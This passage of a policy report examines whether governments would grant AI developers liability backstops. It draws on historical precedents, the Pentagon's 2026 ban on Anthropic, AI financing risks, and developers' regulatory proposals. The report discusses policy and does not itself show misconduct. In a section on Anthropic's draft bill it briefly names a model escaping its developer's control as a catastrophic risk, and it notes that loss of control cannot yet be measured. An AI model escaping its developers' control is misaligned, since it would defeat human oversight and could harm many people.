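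The clubs never agreed to act as guarantors. West of England's *OPA 90* (1994), a notice from one of the clubs to its members, repeated the refusal in December 1994, the month of the deadline, but said that the club's managers would help shipowners use the new schemes. Shoreline and First Line accepted only ships that already belonged to a club. The clubs therefore went on paying for ordinary spills, up to $500 million each, and the new schemes promised to pay only if a club did not. The UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/98* (1998) reported that owners could by then choose from several such schemes, all of which relied on letters from the club.

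The shipowners' prediction failed because they mistook the clubs' refusal to accept direct claims from third parties for a refusal to insure voyages to the United States. Refusing those voyages would have meant turning away the clubs' own members. Once somebody else took on the direct claims, trade could continue, and this small additional risk proved fairly cheap to insure.

The success has limits. Sheehan was confident that the new guarantors had enough reinsurance for several disasters in one year, but no spill on the scale of the *Exxon Valdez* had tested them. When a barge spilled oil off Rhode Island in January 1996, its guarantor paid promptly, but that was an older American insurer that had never joined the refusal. The industry had lost its fight over who would guarantee the first layer of losses, but a public fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil, already paid for damage above the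 owner's liability and for spills where the ship responsible was unknown.

### Why the tankers were different

The table sets out the features most likely to explain why the government held firm against the shipping industry and not against the others.

| Case | Who held out | Time pressure | Alternatives open to the government | What the suppliers paid for public cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, 1957 | Reactor makers and utilities | Little | Build its own reactors, which it declined to do | A small fee based on size |
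| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Four manufacturers, after their insurers withdrew | The coming flu season | None in time | Nothing |
| Covid-19 vaccines in Latin America, 2021 | Pfizer, as reported | A pandemic | Russian and Chinese vaccines | The ordinary vaccine price |
| Childhood vaccines, 1986 | The few remaining manufacturers | Shortages over several years | Few | A tax on each dose, uniform from 1997 |
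| Airline war risk, 2001 | Insurers | One week | None until insurers returned | A premium below the private price |
| Rocket launches, 1988 | Three rocket makers | Little | Foreign rockets, which it did not want to rely on | Nothing |
| Oil tankers, 1994 | Mutual insurers and shipowners | A date that regulators had set | New guarantors | No public cover of the certificates; private fees instead |

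Seven cases can suggest an explanation but cannot establish one, and these seven are on record because somebody bargained in public. A company that asked quietly and got nothing, or that wanted cover and went ahead without it, leaves much less trace. If there were many such companies, indispensable suppliers succeed far less often than the six times in seven recorded here. The cases also rarely show whether a supplier would have carried out its threat, since a government that gives way never finds out. Two threats were tested, one by the shipping rule and one, for a year, by the delay to the nuclear bill, and both times the suppliers carried on. That is a reason to doubt such threats but not to dismiss them, because governments may have stood firm only where they already suspected a bluff.

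The outcomes depended less on time pressure than on who would suffer when the deadline arrived. The shipping dispute had a firm deadline, and the reactor makers got their law without one. In 1976 the flu season would come whether or not the lawyers had finished, and the government would be blamed if people went unvaccinated. In 1994 the Coast Guard had set the date itself, more than four years after the law passed, and a shipowner without a certificate would lose access to the American market while its competitors kept theirs.

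Public fear strengthened some suppliers and weakened others. The vaccine manufacturers gained leverage because people feared an epidemic and wanted the vaccine quickly. After oil washed up on Alaska's beaches, people wanted polluters to pay, and few politicians would have defended an exemption for tankers. Fear might also have weakened the nuclear industry in the 1957 debate, because the commission had just published an estimate that a single accident could kill up to 3,400 people. But no accident had happened. The House struggled to keep enough members in the chamber to vote, and it passed the bill without a recorded count.

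The best explanation is probably that somebody else could supply the guarantee. For the tankers, the law had fixed the maximum sum, the clubs were still paying the ordinary losses, and commercial insurers could price what remained. The airlines' case fits, because the public programme became unnecessary once private insurers offered enough cover again. In 1957, by contrast, the insurance pools had offered everything they could, and in 1976 the insurers would not quote a price. The Latin American case is a partial exception, because other vaccines were available and Argentina still eventually conceded.

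This suggests that the question is whether a government can replace the guarantee, rather than whether it can do without the supplier, as governments usually ask. The United States could not have done without oil tankers in 1994, but it could refuse their insurers because it could replace the guarantee and keep the ships. A government dealing with frontier developers might do the same by requiring proof of a fixed amount of cover that private firms can sell, and refusing to provide that cover itself. Reported policies for AI developers reach only a few hundred million dollars, so a requirement in the tens of billions would put the government back where it was in 1957, when the insurers had already offered all they could.

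## How far governments depend on the leading AI developers

If private insurers can't guarantee a large enough sum, a government's bargaining position depends on how much it needs the developers. In the three-firm example, the government lost 2 in value if one developer withdrew and 30 if all three did, so when they refused jointly, it had to pay them instead of collecting a premium. The figures were invented, but in 2026 the US military stopped working with one of its main developers, which gives a rough idea of how much losing one supplier hurts a government.

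### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon has tried to keep several suppliers. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It had less choice for secret work, at least at first, because Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Much of the military and intelligence agencies' use of AI is secret, so outsiders can't count the suppliers for each task.

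The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its staff to remove all of Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

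When one developer refused the government's terms, the government went without it. The 180-day deadline is some evidence of how hard it was to switch, though it shows how long officials were prepared to wait, not how long the replacement took. Contractors bore part of the burden. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that those relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disrupted operations.

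Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the results conflict. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the judge found that a company openly enforcing limits in its contract was doing neither. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judge also found unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

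On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to meet that test. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude but does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

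The case may not be over, because in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied in November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

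In the litigation, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version built for government, after it was in service. The court relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and its ability, in theory, to send updates. If the government was right to drop the claim, a developer that refused to keep supplying the military could withhold its next model but could not switch off one already running on military networks. The loss would then be small at first and grow as other countries' models improved. Agencies that use a model on the developer's own servers would lose it at once.

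The Pentagon could expel Anthropic because it had other developers to turn to, but nobody has tested what would happen if every developer refused. The Pentagon's reliance on the developers as a group is probably growing. Early in 2026, Hegseth told the armed forces in a memo to become an "AI-first warfighting force".

### The money that links AI companies

For now, a halt in companies' AI spending is a larger risk to economic growth than the loss of any particular model. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026, according to American Banker. That equals about 1.6 percent of American output in each year, although some of the money goes abroad. These companies, often called hyperscalers for their vast data centres, now borrow heavily to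 keep up this spending. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* puts their share of the world's investment-grade bond issues at 10 percent, up from less than 1 percent in 2024.

The effect reaches households through stock prices. *Progress and peril*, a chapter of the BIS annual report, describes strong rallies led by technology and AI-related shares, which made people wealthier and supported their spending.

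AI companies also finance one another. A hyperscaler or chipmaker invests in an AI developer, which then borrows more and promises to buy computing power or chips from the investor. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, written for the IMF, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) added up 14 such deals since 2023.

| Link between the companies | Total | Average per deal | What the failure of the funded company would do |
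|---|---|---|---|
| Equity investment | About $300 billion | $21 billion | Wipe out much or all of the investor's stake |
| Debt | About $650 billion | $46 billion | Leave lenders, or whoever guaranteed the loan, with a loss |
| Promised future purchases | $1.4 trillion | $100 billion | Remove sales that the supplier and its lenders were counting on |

The three totals measure different things, so they can't be added together. The deals are also more uneven than the averages suggest. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* reports that a handful of companies account for most of the financing and promised purchases, and that the companies receiving the investments, which tend to be financially weaker, owe about $320 billion of the debt.

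The IMF grew more worried about this risk during 2026. In April it said the effect of such financing on financial stability "appears modest currently", but in October it warned that the consequences of an AI correction "could be global". Its scenario, in which AI investment and profits disappoint, is still moderate. Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* reports that by 2028 world output would be 0.4 percent lower, investment 1.3 percent lower and consumption 0.6 percent lower. In a world economy of roughly $120 trillion, that is almost $500 billion of lost output a year. Banks would "remain broadly resilient", though heavy borrowing could make things worse.

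The BIS is more concerned about the speed of a correction and about poor disclosure to investors. Some hyperscalers have contractors build data centres, then lease them from the contractors under contracts with exit clauses. The BIS says the terms are "typically poorly disclosed" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If the hyperscalers cut back, builders, chipmakers, AI developers and their private lenders would all lose revenue at once. A BIS official said that a correction could unfold much faster than past banking crises.

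These figures give a government a strong reason to care whether the boom continues, but a weaker reason to offer a liability backstop. The IMF's scenario begins with disappointing profits, which paying accident victims would not fix. A liability backstop would help only if claims from a catastrophe bankrupted a developer and its failure then spread through the deals. The IMF's numbers would be much more useful to developers asking for a debt guarantee or a rescue.

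A company that has bought a large stake in a developer, guaranteed its debts and counted on its orders also has reasons to rescue it, and some of these companies are very rich. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, less than six months' profit would cover its maximum exposure to guarantees of $118 billion, which Daniel Horowitz, a podcast host at the conservative outlet The Blaze, cites as a sign of danger. Alphabet had $265.1 billion in cash and securities. A government could wait for investors like these to act first, which would work if only one developer got into trouble, but in a general downturn the investors would be short of money too. Alphabet's investment spending already exceeded the cash from its operations by about $9 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

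### Whether one developer could replace another

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout in late 2025. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that the others would replace any that failed. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic supports his argument, but only for one customer, which had contracts with rival suppliers.

Replacing a developer for the whole economy would take far more computing power. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that over 80 percent of AI deployments rely on three providers. If the three were the same size, each would serve about 27 percent of the market, and everyone else would have to expand by more than a third to take over the customers of one. They would have little computing power to spare, given the intense demand that Tom's Hardware describes. When a developer goes bankrupt, its rivals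 can take over the data centres it was using and serve its customers from them, but a developer that only refuses to serve the government keeps its computing power and sells it to other customers.

The replacement also has to be good enough. A model a few months behind the best would do for most office work, but perhaps not for defending a network against an attacker with a better one. Customers would have to adapt and retest any software they had built around the old model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give governments a fallback that no developer can withdraw. But they usually trail the best proprietary models, and many of the strongest are hard to use in sensitive government work because they come from Chinese companies.

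Sacks's argument is weakest on finance. A few weeks after OpenAI's finance chief floated a federal backstop, Anton Leicht agreed in his essay *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that a country can need AI without needing OpenAI in particular. But he found it difficult to see how the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's failure, because the deals would collapse and investors would lose faith in AI generally.

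If Leicht is right, the other frontier developers could replace one that refused to sell, but not one that failed, because its failure could bring them down too. In the three-firm example, the government would lose 2 if one developer withdrew its services, but close to 30 if that developer's bankruptcy brought down the other two. A large, indebted developer could therefore have more leverage from the risk of its own bankruptcy than from threatening to withhold its models. It would not need to coordinate with its rivals, since its failure would hurt them anyway.

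### Leicht's case against expecting a rescue

Even so, Leicht doubts that Washington would bail out OpenAI, for three reasons. One is that governments rescue companies for their political importance, not their market value. American carmakers got help in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many people in Michigan, which matters in elections. Lockheed got help in 1971 because the military needed it. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, where presidential elections are rarely close. It could claim strategic importance, but a crash would undermine that claim, because people would ask why such a vital technology had not brought in the revenue its makers forecast.

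This argument is more convincing for a crash caused by poor sales than for one caused by an accident. A developer with a very useful product could still go bankrupt if a defect in it did enormous damage. The government might then conclude that it needed the technology more than ever, and that the developer only needed help with its debts to the victims.

Leicht also argues that a crash would destroy less than it seems. Much of the money is for data centres not yet built and chips not yet shipped, and other companies could use the existing data centres, whereas a closed car factory is expensive to convert. Horowitz objects that AI chips lose value much faster than the buildings around them. He also lists signs of trouble in the debt markets, including HSBC's sale of about $300 million of loans to a New Mexico data-centre project at roughly 85 cents on the dollar. That discount is large for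 a lender, but HSBC found a buyer, which fits Leicht's view that the assets would change hands and keep most of their value.

Horowitz's evidence also suggests that investors do not expect Washington to rescue every company in the AI industry. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that Nvidia backs, has about $50 billion in debt, and Reuters reported in late 2026 that insuring its debt against default cost 1,314 basis points a year. If lenders expected no rescue and a 60 percent loss in a default, that price would imply a 22 percent chance of default each year. Lenders who were confident of a rescue would have charged far less for the same risk. CoreWeave is not a frontier developer, so investors may feel differently about OpenAI or Anthropic.

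Leicht's last reason is that AI is unpopular, and a bailout would be even more so. The November 2026 elections seem to support him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of their candidates had promised to act on data centres. The poll doesn't show which way voters leaned, but Horowitz argues against a bailout from the right, so neither party's supporters seem eager to pay for one. Lawmakers might be more willing to vote for a backstop described as compensation for victims, since the payments would go to injured people.

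A developer can benefit from seeming too big to fail even if it never receives a bailout. In Leicht's view, OpenAI gains mainly from this impression, which reassures investors in its data centres and makes politicians nervous about withdrawing their support. The impression works best when nobody states it openly. After OpenAI's finance chief mentioned a backstop, critics treated even the company's unrelated proposals as requests for a bailout. Openly demanding lenient backstop terms could therefore damage a developer's position.

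### Pressure on Nvidia

The government's treatment of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, is harder to interpret than its treatment of Anthropic. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 in a scandal over his affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value over the following days. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but it had reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

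The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over the board. This 1950 law lets the president make companies put national security orders ahead of commercial ones. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) covers both the Post's account and the Pentagon's reply that the conversations "never happened".

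The Defense Production Act offers no clear way to install a chief executive, but an official told the Post that it could be used to force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which would cut the company's profits. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, the Post also reported that it was unclear whether anyone had passed the idea on to Nvidia, and that a person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors had not felt threatened. Trump has said openly that he convinced the board, and the only dispute is whether anyone considered using the law.

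The episode could be a sign of the government's independence, since a government that can get one of the world's most valuable companies to reverse a decision within a week is not powerless against it. The government also has the power to license Nvidia's exports. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, and that Congress is now considering much tighter rules.

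It could equally be a sign of need. Sources told the Post that Trump and Vance saw Nvidia as important to the economy and Huang as uniquely able to steady the markets. Trump asked Vance to help bring him back while the scandal was dragging down share prices. The White House then helped to restore him, even though his relationship had alarmed its own intelligence officials. It would have had little reason to do that if it could easily have tolerated the fall in Nvidia's shares.

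The government's need for the company explains more of the Nvidia case, where officials used their power to keep the company steady and sought a concession that the markets also wanted. The government's independence from the company explains more of the Anthropic case, although the Pentagon also worried about relying on a supplier it did not fully control. In both cases the government dealt with a single company and did not have to spend public money.

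The bargaining model can include this kind of power. When the three developers refused together, each got free cover and a payment of 1, because a firm without a deal earned nothing. If the government could also impose a loss of 6 on each firm that held out, the firms' combined fallback would fall from 0 to −18, so the joint gain from a deal would rise from 42 to 60. Half of that gain, added to their fallback, would leave the firms 12 ahead. They gain 18 from operating, so they would pay 6 in total, or 2 each, which is the fair premium. But if punishing the firms also cost the government 18, each firm would again get free cover and a payment of 1.

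The ban on Anthropic did little harm to the Pentagon because it could use other developers. If all the leading developers threatened to stop supplying the government, banning them would only cut off the same supply. The Defense Production Act is more useful against a joint refusal, since it might oblige companies to keep supplying the military. The first Trump administration invoked it during the Covid-19 pandemic to have General Motors make ventilators. Forcing researchers to develop a better model would probably be harder.

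A government may also use its leverage for something other than a good price. The Pentagon used it to press Anthropic to drop limits on the use of its model, and Anthropic refused. The White House used it to get Huang his job back. Neither aimed to make a company safer or to charge it for the risks it created. An administration that wanted military cooperation more than a fair premium could offer cheap cover in exchange.

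### A government without a frontier developer of its own

The United Kingdom has much weaker tools. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, and the other leading Western developers are also American. Washington can restrict exports of American chips and could try to do the same with AI models, so British customers could lose access because of a dispute that did not involve their government. Leicht notes that many foreign governments are counting on OpenAI for software and large-scale infrastructure. They have a lot to lose if it changes its plans.

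Britain also has less to offer. American shipping rules worked in 1994 because no owner of oil tankers wanted to lose the American market. A frontier developer might not mind losing the British one, particularly if it was short of computing power and could sell the same capacity elsewhere. Suppose a developer gains £1 billion a year from operating in Britain, and its cover would cost the government an expected £500 million a year. Because rivals could do most of the same work, Britain would lose only £500 million a year in value if the developer left. If the developer had no other use for its computing power, an equal split of the joint gain would give a premium of £500 million, exactly the fair price. If it could earn £800 million from other customers instead, the joint gain would shrink to £200 million and the premium to £100 million, even though Britain would be no more dependent on the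 developer.

Britain could get better terms by negotiating jointly with other countries, because a developer would find it harder to replace all of them. Otherwise, developers could ask each government to match the most generous terms on offer, and a free American backstop would make any British premium look expensive.

Britain's position is easier if an American developer fails. Washington would face most of the pressure for a rescue, and British users would keep their service without contributing to the cost. But the British government would have no say in the decision, and an American rescue might keep the service running without compensating anyone injured in Britain. If Washington did not rescue the developer, British investors and lenders would share the losses.

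## What AI developers have asked for, and whether they act together

A government's dependence on AI developers lowers the price they pay for cover only if they use that dependence to bargain. Since November 2025, American developers and people close to them have asked for help with borrowing, lawsuits and state regulation. No report of these requests mentions a threat to withhold a model. The only reported call for a true liability backstop came from people the press did not name.

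| Date | Request | Who made it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A federal guarantee to help finance AI infrastructure | OpenAI's finance chief, who soon retreated | Debt guarantee |
| April 2026 | An Illinois bill ending liability for some catastrophes | OpenAI, as a supporter | Limit on liability, with no public money |
| June 2026 | A federal framework to replace state AI safety laws | OpenAI | One set of rules, with no public money |
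| September 2026 | A waiver for certain safety conversations | Anthropic's chief executive | Legal exemption, with no public money |
| October 2026 | A federal liability backstop | Unnamed "industry officials" | Liability backstop |
| By early November 2026 | A federal bill to replace some state AI rules | Anthropic | One set of rules, with no public money |

### A guarantee for data centres

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, floated a government guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" for AI computing infrastructure. After critics attacked the idea online, she said she had meant that building industrial capacity "requires the private sector and government playing their part", according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI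 datacenters", in a post linked from The National Memo's *The Big Whine*. Sacks also rejected a federal bailout after her remarks.

If the guarantee Friar raised had cut the interest rate on $100 billion of loans by one percentage point, it would have saved OpenAI $1 billion a year. Altman's denial covered only data centres, not what OpenAI might want if an accident led to huge claims.

Brookings compares the idea to the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, which gave railway companies land and cheap 30-year loans in return for low rates on the federal government's own freight and passengers. Farmers in towns with a single line had no such bargaining power, and could pay twice as much per unit of weight for a short trip as for a longer one on a route with competitors. Congress did not create a regulator until 1887. A government negotiating an AI backstop could make the same mistake by accepting good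 terms for itself as a customer, such as unrestricted military use, and neglecting the people a model might harm.

### A shield against lawsuits

Five months after Friar's remark, OpenAI backed a bill that would have given developers a different kind of protection. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, had introduced Illinois Senate Bill 3444 on 4 February 2026, PPC Land reports. It would have shielded a frontier developer from liability if its model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or over $1 billion in property damage, even if the model had helped someone make or use a biological or nuclear weapon.

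The developer would qualify only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety, security and transparency reports on its website. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Wired's account, in which policy experts called the bill more extreme than those OpenAI had previously supported. Until then, the company had mainly opposed bills that would have made developers liable.

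These terms reverse the layered backstop, in which the developer pays the first part of a loss. If a developer was careless but not reckless and its model caused $900 million in property damage, the developer could owe the full amount. If the damage came to $1.1 billion, it would owe nothing, and the victims would bear the loss unless somebody else compensated them. The protection would also be free, and the same for careful and risky developers. The large developers already publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, so the publication condition would have required little more of them.

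Anthropic opposed the bill. Fortune (2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez, one of its executives, as saying that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, an advocacy group, thought the bill had only a slim chance of passing.

OpenAI could support both the Illinois shield and its later federal proposal without contradicting itself, although the two seem to take different positions. The federal proposal supports liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour (a rule that protects companies from claims if they meet certain conditions), but the Illinois shield was conditional.

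In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give AI labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He argued that holding the creators responsible was the best guarantee of safety. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* sets his claim beside an essay published a few days earlier by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked out voluntary standards. Such a waiver would probably concern antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, and would not cancel a victim's claim. Bessent's description fits OpenAI's position in Illinois much better than it fits Amodei's essay.

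### Who wants a liability backstop

The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 that "some industry officials" had called for a federal liability backstop. The article, which Hindustan Times carried, gives no names, companies or terms, so it is weak evidence of what frontier developers want. "Industry" could mean the insurance industry, since the article draws heavily on brokers and insurers.

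Insurance people such as Trout are prominent among the idea's named advocates. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote his proposal, but that does not commit their employers. Kalinich of Aon, another co-author, warned Congress in July 2025 about "unquantifiable aggregate exposures" from AI. The law firm Browne Jacobson's summary, *Aon Calls For National AI Regulation Framework* (2025), says he asked for a national framework, clear liability rules and viable insurance markets, and mentions no request for public money.

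In the same Journal article, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover. He sells such insurance, so he has reason to overstate demand. If he is right, though, a free backstop would give the developers something they would have paid for.

Critics of the industry also want public financial protection, but with different conditions. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, calls for "financial backstops" alongside licensing, independent safety evaluation and liability. It argues that the state grants shareholders limited liability on the understanding that insurance, regulation or some other arrangement will deal with the harm their company does. This backstop would come with strict supervision, so people who call for a backstop do not necessarily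 want lenient terms.

### The rules developers have drafted

Both leading American start-ups have written proposals for federal regulation, which give some idea of the terms they might seek in a backstop. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, a company would have to submit a powerful model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, before releasing it. CAISI could not block the release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in a critique with the same title from the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

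Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. Khan describes it as modelled on aviation regulation, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic then drafted a bill and gave it to members of Congress, and Politico obtained a copy. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes how narrow the blocking power would be. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

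Even then, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes Anthropic defending these as "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June.

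Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already used the same threshold in a June draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their draft used it to define the risks that companies must plan for, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to comply. Anthropic's bill also uses it as the minimum danger that would let the government stop a model.

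A developer would probably want a backstop to have a lower threshold than that and a longer list of causes. A high threshold and a short list protect the developer when they limit officials' power to shut down a model, but in a backstop they would limit when the government pays. Under Anthropic's three causes, for example, a backstop might not cover a software defect that crippled thousands of hospitals without any cyberattack.

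The role of the judge would transfer more easily. A developer would want a court, rather than a minister, to decide whether it had broken its safety conditions and lost its cover. Anthropic has reason to want this, since the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk a few months before. A court would protect companies from political retaliation, but it would also slow the government and make it prove its case. Officials might hesitate to enforce a condition if each attempt meant a lawsuit against a supplier they needed.

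How models are tested would affect the premium. Anthropic's bill would let companies pay their evaluators directly as long as the pay did not depend on the results, according to Business Today, though an evaluator might still hope for repeat business. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it tests. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan suggests that the government might do the assessments faster and more independently itself, since there are only about five frontier developers.

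Without accepted measurements, officials would find it hard to defend charging one developer more than another. They might base premiums on size instead, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors in 1957. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 makes this more likely, because a risk-based premium needs somebody with the authority and expertise to set it. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, the framework opposes creating a new federal rule-making body for AI and favours existing regulators and industry-led standards.

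### Whether the developers bargain as one

The best evidence that AI developers act together is the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Common Dreams gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia, endorsed independent auditors and safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

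The accord may also give the companies a permanent place to coordinate. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, the government task force putting the accord into effect. He may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could do useful work on testing, but developers could also use it to agree on the terms they wanted from a backstop. A government that had delegated its standards to the industry would have fewer experts of its own to help it resist those terms.

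Amodei's call for the industry to slow down came closer to joint withholding. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, supported it. If the leading companies all delayed their next models, the government would have to wait too, much as it would if they all refused to sell. But the companies presented the delay as a safety measure, and Amodei asked for permission to hold some of the necessary conversations. No report shows them offering to speed up again in return for money or legal protection.

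OpenAI and Anthropic also agree that federal rules should replace at least some state ones. A single national standard would save every developer the cost of complying with different laws, so each has reason to support it without coordinating with the others. The two companies disagree on what the standard should require. Anthropic would give the government a narrow power to block releases, while OpenAI would give it none.

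The developers took opposite sides on liability, the subject closest to a backstop. Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill even though the shield would have protected it too, which is hard to reconcile with a common front. It may have judged that supporting the bill would damage its reputation for caution, or it may believe that it is safer than its rivals and would gain least from protection that ignored risk. Either motive would give a government an opening to make separate offers. In the three-firm example, a government that won over one developer no longer had to pay the other two to accept coverage.

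Fortune describes the dispute as part of a continuing feud in which the two chief executives have criticised each other's approach to safety. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reports that AI companies have put significant resources into shaping state and federal policy. The total does not show whether they were paying for the same policies.

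The record so far fits a group of rivals that cooperate where their interests coincide. This threatens a government less than a cartel would, but it may be enough to produce a lenient backstop. Developers could separately support the same free government cover, as they support a national standard, and a trade association could lobby for it without any developer refusing to do business.

### What the companies have won

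The technology industry has tried for more than a year, mostly without success, to get Congress to override state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered onerous.

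The narrower Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two software and technology trade groups among the draft's supporters. Public Citizen, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI objected. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

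On 19 November Trahan changed that ban into a federal minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the change as another setback for the industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions.

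These defeats are evidence against the idea that governments will give indispensable companies whatever they want. The industry had the president's support, an argument about competition with China and a large estimate of the savings, and it still lost by 98 votes. A backstop might do better, because overriding state laws takes power from governors and state legislators, who object at once, while a backstop imposes a possible cost on future taxpayers. Winning the fight over state laws would not have removed the liability problem, because the June draft preserved state laws of general application, which would normally include ordinary negligence law.

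The administration was more accommodating on cyber incidents. In October the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report safety incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). When it met at the White House on 12 November, it was discussing relief from legal consequences.

Accounts of that meeting differ over who would benefit. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, cites an official statement that the options would let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks and weaknesses without fearing legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* similarly reports that the task force was encouraging regulators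 not to punish companies whose defences an AI had overwhelmed.

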